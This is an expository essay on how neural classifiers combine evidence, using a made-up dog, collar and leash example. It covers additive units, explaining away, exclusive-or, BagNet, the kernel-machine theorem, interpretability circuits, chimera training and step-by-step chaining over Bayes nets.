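Leashes clip to collars, so an animal on a leash almost always wears a collar, whatever kind of animal it is. Suppose that 95% of leashed dogs and 90% of other leashed subjects wear one, and that the other percentages stay the same. Given the leash, the collar has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, so it should add 0.05 to the log-odds, but the unit adds 1.79.

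Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 subjects, 200 are dogs, and 80 of these are on a leash, 76 of them with a collar. Of the 800 other subjects, 40 are on a leash, 36 of them with a collar. The probability that a subject with both a leash and a collar is a dog is therefore 76/112, or 0.68. "Dog" is still the best guess, so a test that only checked labels would not reveal the fault. But someone who relied on 0.92 would expect about one error in thirteen such photographs and would find about one in three.

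The share of dogs is 0.60 given a collar and 0.67 given a leash whether or not leashes clip to collars, so more photographs of the three kinds already in the training set would not reveal the error. Photographs with both cues would reveal it, but the adding unit would still be wrong about at least one kind of photograph, because it would have only three numbers with which to match four shares of dogs.

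A network can also count evidence twice because of the way it is wired. *Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a network in which every feature of an object is connected to every other. Raising the estimated probability that the object glows in the dark raises the estimated probability that it contains vanadium, which in turn raises the estimate that it glows. The network's output becomes more confident without any new observation. The dog classifier avoids this loop because it passes information in only one direction, but it still gives full weight to a collar that the leash already made probable.

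### A collar with another explanation

In a pet shop, collars and leashes hang on the wall because they are for sale, so someone who recognises the shop no longer needs a dog to explain the collar. This is called explaining away, in which a cue loses its force as evidence once another cause of it is found. The shop makes the collar irrelevant to whether a dog is present, though the shop need not be evidence against one.

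Suppose 20% of photographs taken in the shop show a dog, as elsewhere, and the merchandise is equally likely to appear whether or not a dog does. The correct probability of a dog is then 0.20, whatever merchandise is on the wall. The adding unit can receive "shop" as a third cue, but it can give that cue only one weight. The table shows the correction each photograph needs and the result of a weight of −1.94, halfway between the smallest and largest corrections.

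| On the wall of the shop | Added by the cues | Correction needed | Output with a shop weight of −1.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| A collar | 1.79 | −1.79 | 0.18 |
| A leash | 2.08 | −2.08 | 0.22 |
| Both | 3.87 | −3.87 | 0.63 |

With this weight the unit outputs "dog" for a wall that displays both items and almost rules out a dog when the wall is bare. A more negative weight would repair the bottom row and make the others worse. What the unit needs is for the shop to switch off the collar's weight and the leash's weight, and a sum of fixed weights cannot do that. (A further layer, with neurons that respond to a collar in a shop as a single feature, could.)

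The vet doesn't have this difficulty, because she can work out from what she knows about shops that merchandise is no sign of a dog, even if she has never seen a photograph of a shop. Being able to change how much a piece of evidence counts is a large part of what people mean when they say someone has thought about the evidence and not merely tallied it.

### Exclusive-or

In the extreme case, each cue on its own favours the label, but the two together count against it. Suppose a kennel puts either a collar or a slip lead (a leash with a built-in loop that replaces the collar) on each of its dogs, but never both. The stuffed dogs in its display window wear both or neither. A real dog is then present exactly when one cue appears without the other. Logicians call this exclusive-or (XOR).

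No choice of weights makes the adding unit label all four cases correctly. It would need a score above zero for each cue alone:

b + w_c > 0 and b + w_l > 0

and a score below zero for neither cue and for both:

b < 0 and b + w_c + w_l < 0

Adding the first pair gives 2b + w_c + w_l > 0, but adding the second pair gives 2b + w_c + w_l < 0, and these cannot both be true.

If no training photograph shows both cues, the unit can still give a confident output for a subject that has both. Suppose 10% of the training subjects with neither cue are real dogs, as are 90% of those with exactly one. The unit matches these shares exactly with b = −2.20 and a weight of 4.39 for each cue. For a stuffed dog with both a collar and a lead, the sum is 6.59 and the output is 0.999.

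Yudkowsky gives an example with the same structure, in which objects contain either vanadium or palladium. A sea-blue colour or a round shape alone is strong evidence for vanadium, but objects that are both sea-blue and round always contain palladium. He says the simple networks he discusses can hardly represent this "without extra nodes".

Dawson and Gupta measured how much such dependence between cues matters in practice. They trained units with four inputs, A, B, X and Y, to predict whether a reward would follow. In their baseline simulation, each cue that was present had its own chance of producing the reward (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), regardless of the other cues. Dawson and Gupta call such cues independent, though the rule differs slightly from adding log-odds. For instance, A and B together give a reward with probability 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52. The units' outputs still accounted for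 95% of the variation in the actual probabilities. They did worst when no cue was present, giving 0.15 on average when the right answer was zero, a value a sigmoid never quite reaches.

Dawson and Gupta then made the reward depend on X and Y jointly:

| Reward signalled by | With probability 0.6 | With probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y both present | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Exactly one of X and Y present (XOR) | 0.28 | 0.87 |

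The entries are R², the share of the variation in the true probabilities that the units' outputs captured. As expected, the units did very poorly on exclusive-or when the reward was frequent. When the reward was rare, they did almost equally well on both relations, because X and Y then had little effect on the outcome. A measure of how strongly X and Y depended on each other, given whether there was a reward, accounted for 98% of the variation in fit across the 400 units, while the type of relation ("both" or "exactly one") accounted for only 25%.

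In every case the weights nearly matched those of a logistic regression on the same data, so the units' sums were close to the best available, and training doesn't explain the poor fits. An adding unit can therefore look competent on a wide range of tasks, but its success shows little about whether it could handle cues that interact, because the interactions in those tasks may have been weak.

### How far addition goes on real photographs

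Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) lists labelling mistakes collected by Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics. Sheep that were on a leash or had been picked up were labelled as dogs, and sheep indoors as cats. Goats in trees were labelled as birds or, occasionally, giraffes. Microsoft's software also tagged sheep in green landscapes that contained none.

We would expect these mistakes if the software added up cues from the surroundings and cues from the animal in the same way. In the two-cue unit, a leash brings the score to 2.08 − 1.39 = 0.69, so a fleece would need a weight below −0.69 to keep a leashed sheep from being classified as a dog. If the sheep also wore a collar, the fleece would need a weight below −2.48. But a network that had learned "furry animal on a leash" as a single feature could make the same mistake, so these mistakes do not show that the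 software was adding cues.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested addition more directly by building a network that could combine evidence from different parts of an image only by adding it. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, long the standard kind for images, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Brendel and Bethge altered a well-known network, ResNet-50, so that each of its final features depended only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet, computes a score for each label from each square, averages the scores over all the squares, and converts the averages into probabilities. A square's scores don't depend on its position in the image or on the content of squares elsewhere.

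With squares of 33 pixels, the correct label was among BagNet's five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of the test photographs. With squares of 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known early deep network. Older methods that counted local features and ignored their positions had reached about 75%. BagNet is less impressive when only its top label counts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, give its accuracy as 61.3% with the largest squares and 41.4% with the smallest.

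Because the final step is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could look up which squares had produced a decision. The squares that counted most towards the label "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera. The model classified a picture of a cleaver next to a cucumber as a Granny Smith apple because of the cucumber's green edges. Brendel and Bethge also note that a picture of five separate wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, since the sum doesn't depend on whether there is a frame and a saddle.

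BagNet adds up evidence across squares, but within each square it has the many layers of an ordinary deep network and can combine edges and colours in complicated ways. A square that contains both a buckle and the clip of a leash could yield a feature for the two together. The result shows that a network can classify many photographs correctly by adding up evidence from small regions, once a more complicated process has extracted that evidence.

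Did ordinary networks of the time work in the same way? Brendel and Bethge covered parts of an image, singly and all together, and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell. For a network that adds up separate regions,

fall with all parts covered = sum of the falls with each part covered alone

VGG-16, a popular network from before ResNet, came close to simply adding up the evidence from image parts more than 30 pixels apart. It also still recognised most images after a procedure scrambled their layout but kept their textures, with its accuracy falling from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet followed a similar strategy "at least in part". They needed the qualification because, in their own results, deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this strategy.

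Later work makes it hard to extend that conclusion to newer networks. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that can be arranged to form either of two animals or objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognises both. A classifier that scored each tile separately and added the scores would reach the same total for both pictures, so it could never get both right. Guessing among the nine possible categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Their squares can straddle the seams between tiles, so their low scores also show that features at the seams were not enough for the task.

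The best of the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested came close to human performance. Scores depended heavily on training. A vision transformer (a network that can relate any part of an image to any other) scored 23.6% after training on labelled images. SigLIP, a model of the same type and size that had learned to match images with text, scored 77.8%. Both ranked the right label first for about three quarters of the ImageNet photographs, so the difference had not shown up in their accuracy on ordinary images.

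A model that can use the arrangement of parts may still rarely need to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into a grid of tiles, shuffled the tiles and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
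| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with text | 96% | 76% |

Shuffling nine large tiles destroys the layout of the whole picture, but it did little harm to the better-trained networks' performance. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, so these were easy cases. Shuffling small tiles did more harm because it broke up local shapes, such as an eye or a paw, that the older network relied on heavily.

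People also kept nearly all their accuracy with the large tiles, even though they can relate the parts of a picture. Adding up local evidence works well on easy photographs, so success on them cannot show whether a network is limited to that strategy. The anagrams do show that several networks available in 2025 were not limited to it. But they test sensitivity to where the parts are, and a network with that sensitivity might still give a collar its full weight as evidence in a pet shop.

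### A sum over training examples

A theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) seems to support the view that every trained network merely adds, however many layers it has. A kernel machine stores training examples, measures how similar each new input is to them using a function called the kernel, and outputs a weighted sum of the similarities.

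The idea behind the proof is simple. A training step on a collar photograph changes the weights. If the output for some new photograph depends on the same weights, that output changes too, and by more the more the two dependences are alike. The final output for the new photograph is therefore its output before training plus all the changes that the training examples caused along the way. In symbols,

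y(x) = b(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) · K(x, x_i)

where x is the new input, x_i is a training example and b(x) is the output of the untrained network. The coefficient a_i reflects how strongly the errors on example i pushed the weights during training. The kernel K compares two lists of slopes, which give the effect on the output of a small change in each weight. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products and accumulates the result over the whole of training:

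K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇_w y(x) · ∇_w y(x_i) dt

For the score z of the two-cue unit, the slope is always 1 for b, and for each cue's weight it is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. The list of slopes is therefore (1, 1, 1) for the photograph with both cues, (1, 1, 0) for a collar photograph, (1, 0, 1) for a leash photograph and (1, 0, 0) for a photograph with neither. Per unit of training time, the photograph with both cues has a similarity of 2 to every collar or leash photograph and 1 to the rest, and its score is a weighted sum over the old photographs.

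Domingos writes that kernel machines simply memorise the data, and that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations. On this reading, a deep network would label a photograph "dog" by taking a weighted vote of the training photographs it has memorised.

His proof assumes that training moves the weights in infinitely small steps, but real training takes larger steps on randomly chosen batches of examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to finite steps for several training methods used in practice, including Adam. Their version describes the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. It requires the network's function to be smooth, which excludes networks with the ordinary ReLU.

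The formula differs from an ordinary kernel machine because its coefficients a_i depend on the new input x instead of being fixed for each training example. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after his proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, object that this dependence makes the coefficients difficult to interpret. They say that the rate at which the output changes at any given moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The measure of similarity also changes as the network learns and comes to depend on the data, as Guo and colleagues stress. They note that real networks clearly outperform kernel machines whose kernel is set at random before training.

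The theorem describes a sum over training examples, whereas the dispute about the dog classifier concerns sums over cues. A network with an extra layer can learn exclusive-or by gradient descent. If its functions are smooth and the steps are small, the theorem applies, so its output for each case is a sum of contributions from the training examples. Yet no sum of fixed weights on the two cues can match the way the network combines them. The theorem therefore does not show that a deep network gives a collar the same weight in a pet shop as in a park.

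Concluding from the theorem that a network cannot reason requires a further premise, that nothing whose output equals such a sum can be reasoning. Suppose someone trained a smooth network by gradient descent until it carried out logical proofs, with a separate internal state for each line, and always got them right. The formula would hold for this network too, because the theorem applies regardless of what a network has learned or how many layers it has. Domingos also applies it to Bayesian networks, which explicitly model how causes and effects depend on one another. If we accepted the further premise, we would have to say that the proof network does not reason, however faithfully it goes from line to line, merely because of how it acquired its weights. The formula relates a finished network to its training history but does not specify which steps the network takes when it processes an input.

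Kernel machines do badly far from their training examples, so a sceptic could argue that gradient descent will never produce such a prover. Domingos does use the theorem to explain why deep networks can fail on inputs unlike those they have seen. But distance here is measured between lists of slopes, so inputs that look nothing alike can be close. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which are all close in this sense, however far apart they are on the curve. Two arguments about different subjects might also be close if they shared a logical form. How far a network's competence extends therefore has to be tested by experiment. Courtois and colleagues found that networks mastered some simple tasks completely, but when they had to work out which regions of a drawing were connected, they failed on shapes too different from those in training.

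## Detecting combinations and relations

A classifier that only sums its inputs with fixed weights cannot count a collar as evidence elsewhere but ignore it in a pet shop. Adding a hidden layer of two neurons between the inputs and the output makes this possible.

### A network with two hidden units

The network below has three inputs, collar, leash and shop, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero:

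h₁ = ReLU(collar + leash − shop − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1.79 · collar + 2.08 · leash + 3.87 · shop − 3.87)

The output unit receives the cues directly, as before, and also the two hidden units:

z = −1.39 + 1.79 · collar + 2.08 · leash − 1.74 · h₁ − h₂

The first hidden unit rises above zero only when a collar and a leash appear together outside a shop. Its weight of −1.74 then cuts the collar's contribution from 1.79 to 0.05, which corrects for double counting the leash and the collar it clips to.

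The second unit stays at zero outside a shop, because the collar and the leash together add at most 3.87 and the unit subtracts 3.87. In a shop, the unit also adds 3.87, which cancels the subtraction and leaves exactly what the collar and the leash contribute to the score. The output unit then subtracts that contribution from the score.

| Cues in the photograph | h₁ and h₂ elsewhere | Output elsewhere | h₁ and h₂ in the shop | Output in the shop |
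|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0.20 | 0 and 0 | 0.20 |
| Collar | 0 and 0 | 0.60 | 0 and 1.79 | 0.20 |
| Leash | 0 and 0 | 0.67 | 0 and 2.08 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 and 0 | 0.68 | 0 and 3.87 | 0.20 |

All eight outputs are correct, including the one for the fully stocked shop wall that the adding unit took for a dog.

This depends on ReLU. Without it, each hidden unit would be a weighted sum of the cues, and so would the output, so a collar would add the same amount in every photograph. Because ReLU sets a unit to zero in some photographs and not in others, a collar can add 1.79 on its own, 0.05 beside a leash and nothing in a shop. ReLU also makes it easy to compute the kennel's exclusive-or as collar + lead − 2 · ReLU(collar + lead − 1), which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise.

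We set these weights by hand. Training on the collar-and-leash photographs could not have produced the weight of −1.74, because none of them shows both cues and h₁ never fires. A hidden layer can represent an interaction between cues, but the network can learn that interaction only if the training data include examples of it.

### Somewhere in the picture, or attached

The first hidden unit would also fire for a collared cat asleep under a leash on a hook. Its inputs record only that a collar and a leash are both somewhere in the image. Someone who looks at a leash to learn about an animal usually relies on a relation between the two, namely that the leash is attached to a collar the animal is wearing.

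For co-occurrence, the network needs one number per item for the whole image. It can look for a collar at every position and keep the strongest response, which discards the position. For attachment, it has to compare the items before it discards their positions:

attached = max over p of ReLU(collar_p + clip_p − 1)

Here p ranges over the positions in the image, collar_p is 1 if there is a collar at position p, and clip_p is 1 if there is a leash clip there. A convolutional network can compute this easily because it applies the same weights at every position. The result only approximates whether the leash is attached, since a leash that hangs just behind the collar would give the same result.

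Detecting that something is "on this animal" requires more. Suppose two photographs each show a dog and a sheep. In one the dog wears a collar, and in the other the sheep does. Both contain a dog, a sheep and a collar, so a network that first reduces the image to a list of things present must give the same answer to both, however many hidden layers follow. To tell them apart, a network must represent which animal wears the collar. It could have one unit for collared dogs and another for collared sheep, but ten animals and ten accessories would require a hundred units, and if training never showed a goat with a bell, there would be no unit for that pairing. Alternatively, it could represent animals and accessories separately and mark which go together. This is a form of variable binding, which means assigning particular things to roles, here wearer and thing worn.

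### Windows above, wheels below

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for combinations of this kind inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its neurons work like h₁ and h₂. They called a set of features and the weights connecting them a circuit. They worked out what a neuron responded to from the real and computer-generated images that excited it most, then examined its incoming weights.

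One neuron in a middle-to-late layer detected cars by responding to windows at the top of the region it covered and wheels at the bottom. Wheels above windows should therefore excite it less than a car does, although the parts are the same. The neuron detects how the parts are arranged as well as whether they occur together, but that arrangement is fixed in its weights.

The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Over three of them the network keeps two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to either. Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases". Reduced to one step, it looks like this:

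head = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

L and R are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The result is high when one is strong and the other weak, which is why Olah and colleagues noted its resemblance to exclusive-or. They were surprised that training had produced this circuit, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They add that some connections bypass the two pathways. Position also matters elsewhere in the circuit, where units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side.

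The evidence for the dog-head circuit came mostly from reading the weights, and Olah and colleagues left testing it by editing the weights for later. They did test their account of simpler neurons that detect curves. They set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following that account, and the result behaved much like the original. They described their evidence that the same circuits form in other networks as anecdotal.

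They also found that a combination need not have its own neuron. In the layer after the car detector, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. So even if a trained network computes the conjunction, a search may not find a single neuron like h₁ for it.

### Circuits in newer networks

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, automated the search for circuits in vision transformers. They took photographs of objects such as zebras, and made copies in which software replaced the object with plausible background. They then ran the network with some connections carrying signals from the original and the rest carrying signals from the copy, and discarded every connection whose removal hardly affected the score for the object's class. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to classify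 images of a given class almost perfectly.

Circuits for related classes overlapped, with the circuit for one breed of corgi sharing far more connections with that of another corgi than with that of a revolver. Żukowska and colleagues could also merge the circuits for different classes and use the result to tell two classes apart, without further training. This suggests that the network has somewhat separate means of recognising different classes, and that these still work when combined. But each circuit is for a whole class. The copies lack the entire zebra, so the method finds the connections that carry information about zebras but doesn't show whether it matters that the legs are under the body.

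Other recent circuit work has a similar gap. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) pools an image's patches because there are too many to trace individually, so it describes how features interact regardless of where they are. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this kind of research on vision transformers "still emerging". For now, experiments that rearrange the images give clearer evidence about arrangement than circuit work does.

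### Moving the parts

Doshi and colleagues scored networks on visual anagrams, the pairs of pictures made of the same tiles, and also investigated where in a network it takes the arrangement of the tiles into account. In a vision transformer, each patch of the image draws information from other patches through attention. They restricted this exchange at different depths in DINOv2-B/14, a transformer that had learned from unlabelled images and solved 61% of the anagram pairs. Its score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could draw only on neighbours within one or two patches, but hardly changed when they could draw only on patches further away.

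The networks' internal representations matched this result. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, which solved 78% of the pairs, a wolf and an elephant made of the same tiles had more similar representations than two wolves made of different tiles. In the late layers, the two wolves were more similar, and sharing tiles no longer made any difference. ResNet-50, which solved 17%, did not show this change. The better networks therefore combine distant parts to compute something that the separate parts do not contain. Doshi and colleagues point out that they tested the shapes of whole objects, which leaves open whether a network builds those shapes from reusable parts.

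A network that can use arrangement does not always do so. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested models on photographs of things that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. The models had to sort each face-like region into human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The table covers 400 regions in which people had seen a non-human face. It gives the percentage that each model called human when the region was intact, when it was cut into an 8 × 8 grid and the tiles shuffled, and when it was replaced with its average colour.

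| Model | Intact | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 59.0 | 100 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

Only the first two answered "human" less often once the face was gone. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but the controls show that Qwen2-VL would also call a blank patch human. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When it mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, LLaVA-1.5 called 96% of the intact regions and all of the shuffled ones human. Conversely, the smaller CLIP model began to favour the intact regions (36% against 22%) when Chen and colleagues gave it four descriptions of each category instead of one. Wording has unusual influence on ambiguous pictures like these, so the results may have little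 bearing on clear photographs, but they show that sensitivity to arrangement can depend as much on the question as on the model.

Changes of layout also seem harder to detect than missing objects. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) tested programs that score computer-generated scenes against a written description. The programs distinguished the intact scene from one containing only its largest object in 73–92% of comparisons. When the layout was scrambled instead, most succeeded in only 55–66%, and guessing would presumably give about 50%. The best program reached 71%, but it doesn't use the description, so it may only have detected that the scrambled scenes looked odd.

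Meanwhile, current models still lean on what usually appears together. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is by comparing how often both appear in the same image with how often this would happen by chance:

typicality(A, B) = log[P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))] / −log P(A and B)

The value is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never appear together. In the made-up collection where leashes clip to collars, 20% of subjects have a collar, 12% have a leash and 11.2% have both. The value is therefore 0.70.

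Gairola and colleagues then compared how well models recognised an object beside typical and atypical objects, for instance a dog with a frisbee and a dog with a spoon. Five kinds of model did between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points worse when the pairing was atypical. The object was present in both sets of photographs, so the difference is not just appropriately low confidence in an unlikely label. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not reduce it. Pasting atypical objects into the training images reduced the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes. The typicality measure ignores where objects are, so these results concern only co-occurrence. A network may be able to tell a wolf from an elephant by the arrangement of their parts and still be worse at recognising a dog beside a spoon.

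### Joining features from different images

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, address the problem of combinations that training data lack. They wanted networks to notice when an image breaks a rule that someone has supplied, such as "if there is a leash, there is a collar". Such a rule fails in just one of four cases:

| Leash | Collar | The rule | In ordinary photographs |
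|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Holds | Common |
| No | Yes | Holds | Common |
| No | No | Holds | Common |
| Yes | No | Fails | Rare or absent |

A network trained on ordinary photographs can score almost perfectly by always answering that the rule holds. It may also find a shortcut, such as associating the overall look of certain images with the answer instead of checking separately for a leash and a collar.

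Their remedy is chimera training, after the mythical animal made of parts of others. An image network first turns each photograph into a list of features. A small network, called a gate, has one slot for the leash and one for the collar, and each slot receives a whole list. Ordinarily both lists come from the same photograph. In chimera training they come from different ones:

gate input = [features of photograph i, features of photograph j]

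correct answer = "if there is a leash in i, there is a collar in j"

Suppose photograph i shows a dog with a leash and a collar, and photograph j shows a cat with a bare neck. The first list includes a leash and the second has no collar, so the rule "if there is a leash, there is a collar" fails. Nobody had to find or draw a leash without a collar, because the combination exists only in the gate's input. The correct answer is certain because it follows from the photographs' labels and the meaning of "if". The gate has to read the leash from the first list and the collar from the second, because the lists no longer describe the same scene.

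For the test, Ascárate and colleagues returned to ordinary images and videos, some of which broke the rules. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen item that obeys the rule. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Test material | Probabilities combined as if independent | Gates trained on single images or videos | One network per rule, trained on chimeras | Gates trained on chimeras |
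|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, videos of moving shapes (26 rules) | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages, photographs (16 rules) | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| VidOR, users' own videos (35 rules) | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.724 |

The 0.500s appear because Ascárate and colleagues had removed all violations from the training data. The right answer for each complete rule was therefore always the same, and the gates had no examples of a broken rule to learn from. The last two columns compare the gates, which follow a rule's logical structure step by step, with a single network that predicts in one go whether the whole rule holds. The single network did nearly as well, so Ascárate and colleagues credit most of the gain to the missing combinations that chimeras supply and little of it to the step-by-step structure.

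The first column again shows how assuming independence can hurt performance. Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent scored an almost perfect 0.9995 on still images, with rules about simple attributes such as a blue sphere or a green cube. The same method scored 0.750 with rules about collisions and their timing, where one event depends on another.

Chimera training suits part of the collar-and-leash example. An "and" gate could receive a collar photograph in one slot and a leash photograph in the other, with the answer "both present". This would pair two groups of photographs that ordinary training never brings together. But the network would learn only to recognise that both cues are present. It would not learn how likely an animal with both is to be a dog, because that depends on facts about animals and cannot be derived from a rule of logic.

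The method also cannot build a relation out of its parts, since a leash in one photograph is not attached to a collar in another. Some VidOR rules mention relations, such as a child being next to a toy. But each relation is a ready-made label that the image network learns to detect as a whole, and the gates only combine the labels.

### A logical operation or a longer pattern

Outside a shop, h₁ has the truth table of "and", and in that sense the hand-built network performs a logical operation that the adding unit could not. But one could equally call h₁ a template for things with a collar and a leash. A harness consists of several straps, and few people would describe recognising one as a logical inference about straps. For one unit with one pair of inputs, there is no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

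h₁ joins only collars and leashes, whereas the "and" of symbolic logic can join any two sentences. A network that handled every pair of 20 cues this way would need 190 such units, each with its own training examples. The unit that cancels both cues in a shop is just as specific. In a theatre's props room, full of collars and leashes that belong to no animal, this unit would stay at zero and the network would output 0.68. The vet would see that what she knows about shops applies here too. Making evidence depend on context is an advance on addition, but a network can do it with a list of exceptions, without knowing why collars in shops are no evidence of dogs.

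The case that the network does more than match a template would be stronger if it represented the parts separately and could combine them in new ways. Part of this is visible in the circuits. A collar feature should respond to collars without leashes, and several later features should use it. Olah and colleagues found this kind of reuse among simple features, where the same curve detectors feed detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

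Recombination needs a test with new pairings. Suppose a model learns from pictures of ten kinds of animals wearing ten kinds of accessories, with 20 of the 100 pairings withheld. Every animal and every accessory still appears in training. The test pictures contain two animals and two accessories, in withheld pairings only, for example a goat with a bell and a sheep with a bandana, and the model has to say which animal is wearing the bell. A list of the things present cannot give the answer, because it would be the same if the animals swapped accessories. Stored templates for the trained pairings cannot give it either. A model that answered correctly across many such pictures would very probably be representing the animals and the accessories separately, along with which goes with which. (An experimenter could check this by intervening on the representation of the bell inside the network.)

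The chimera-trained gates pass a weaker version of this test, since they recognise real violations without having trained on any. But the researchers recombined the parts for them and labelled every new combination with the right answer. A model would have to combine the parts itself to name the goat.

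## Chaining facts that were learned apart

In every version of the collar-and-leash example so far, training connected each cue directly with the label. Now suppose the network learns from two separate sets of photographs. The first is labeled "collar" or "no collar", and from it the network learns that animals on leashes nearly always wear collars. The second is labeled "dog" or "other" and shows no leashes. The network then receives a picture of an animal on a leash, with its neck hidden under thick fur, and has to estimate the probability that the animal is a dog.

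### From leash to collar to dog

Three percentages are enough to work this out by hand. Suppose that 90% of leashed animals wear a collar, that 60% of animals with a collar are dogs, and that 10% of animals without one are dogs. Write L for "there is a leash", with C and D as before. The animal either wears a collar or does not, so

P(D | L) = P(C | L) · P(D | C) + P(¬C | L) · P(D | ¬C) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

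This is chaining. The collar is an intermediate conclusion, something the reasoner works out on the way and on which the answer depends.

The calculation assumes that a leash affects the probability of "dog" only through the collar. Among animals with collars, and also among those without, leashed animals must be dogs no more often than the rest. This is probably false on real streets, since people walk their dogs and let their collared cats out alone. It was also false in the made-up collection where leashes clip to collars. There, 112 of the 120 leashed subjects had a collar, so chaining gives a probability of 0.57, but 80 of the 120 (0.67) were dogs. This error could not be detected from the two sets of photographs, because neither shows a leash together with the label "dog" or "other".

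Adding up direct cues assumes instead that the collar and the leash are independent once one knows whether the animal is a dog. When a collar is in plain view, the adding unit still counts the leash in full, whereas in the chain the leash no longer matters, because it is only evidence of a collar. In the new example, the adding unit learns nothing about leashes, because no photograph labelled "dog" or "other" shows one. If the leash's weight starts at zero, the unit ignores the leash and outputs 0.20, the general share of dogs.

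A network that chains can be nearly as simple. If c is its estimate of the probability of a collar, it needs only

probability of a dog = 0.1 + 0.5 · c

The output is 0.60 for a visible collar (c = 1), 0.10 for a bare neck, and 0.55 for the leash (c = 0.9). The hard part is getting the estimate from the leash into this formula. The network learned about dogs only from visible collars, and neither set of photographs required it to apply that knowledge to a collar it had only inferred. It could learn to output "collar" for a leash and "dog" for a buckled strap without connecting the two.

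### Writing the intermediate step down

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, built a larger version of this problem. They generated Bayes nets, each a map of which of its 100 yes-or-no variables influence which others. For each of ten nets, they trained a small language model from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of only a few variables close together in the net. For 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not direct neighbours, no sample contained both variables. They then tested the models on estimating the probability of one variable in a pair given the value of the other.

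The models could answer at once or first write down values for other variables. In the leash example, a model using the second method would write "collar" in about nine runs out of ten and "no collar" in the tenth. It would then put the probability of a dog at 0.6 after "collar" and 0.1 after "no collar", for an average of 0.55. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten runs in this way. Intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate. Models that chose the variables themselves did about as well as models that received the right ones from the researchers, while irrelevant variables did not help.

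The benefit of writing steps depended on the training samples. There was no substantial gain when the samples contained almost every variable. If the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models had no reliable links to chain. Models trained on well-grouped samples gave nearly perfect answers without writing steps for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training.

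There is also a proof, for variables that form a simple chain. It concerns an idealised learner whose training includes a pull towards spreading its probability evenly. For two variables that never occur together, the direct estimate is 1/n, where n is the number of possible values, so the learner is merely guessing. The estimate through the intermediate variables is

λ · (true probability) + (1 − λ) · 1/n, with λ between 0 and 1

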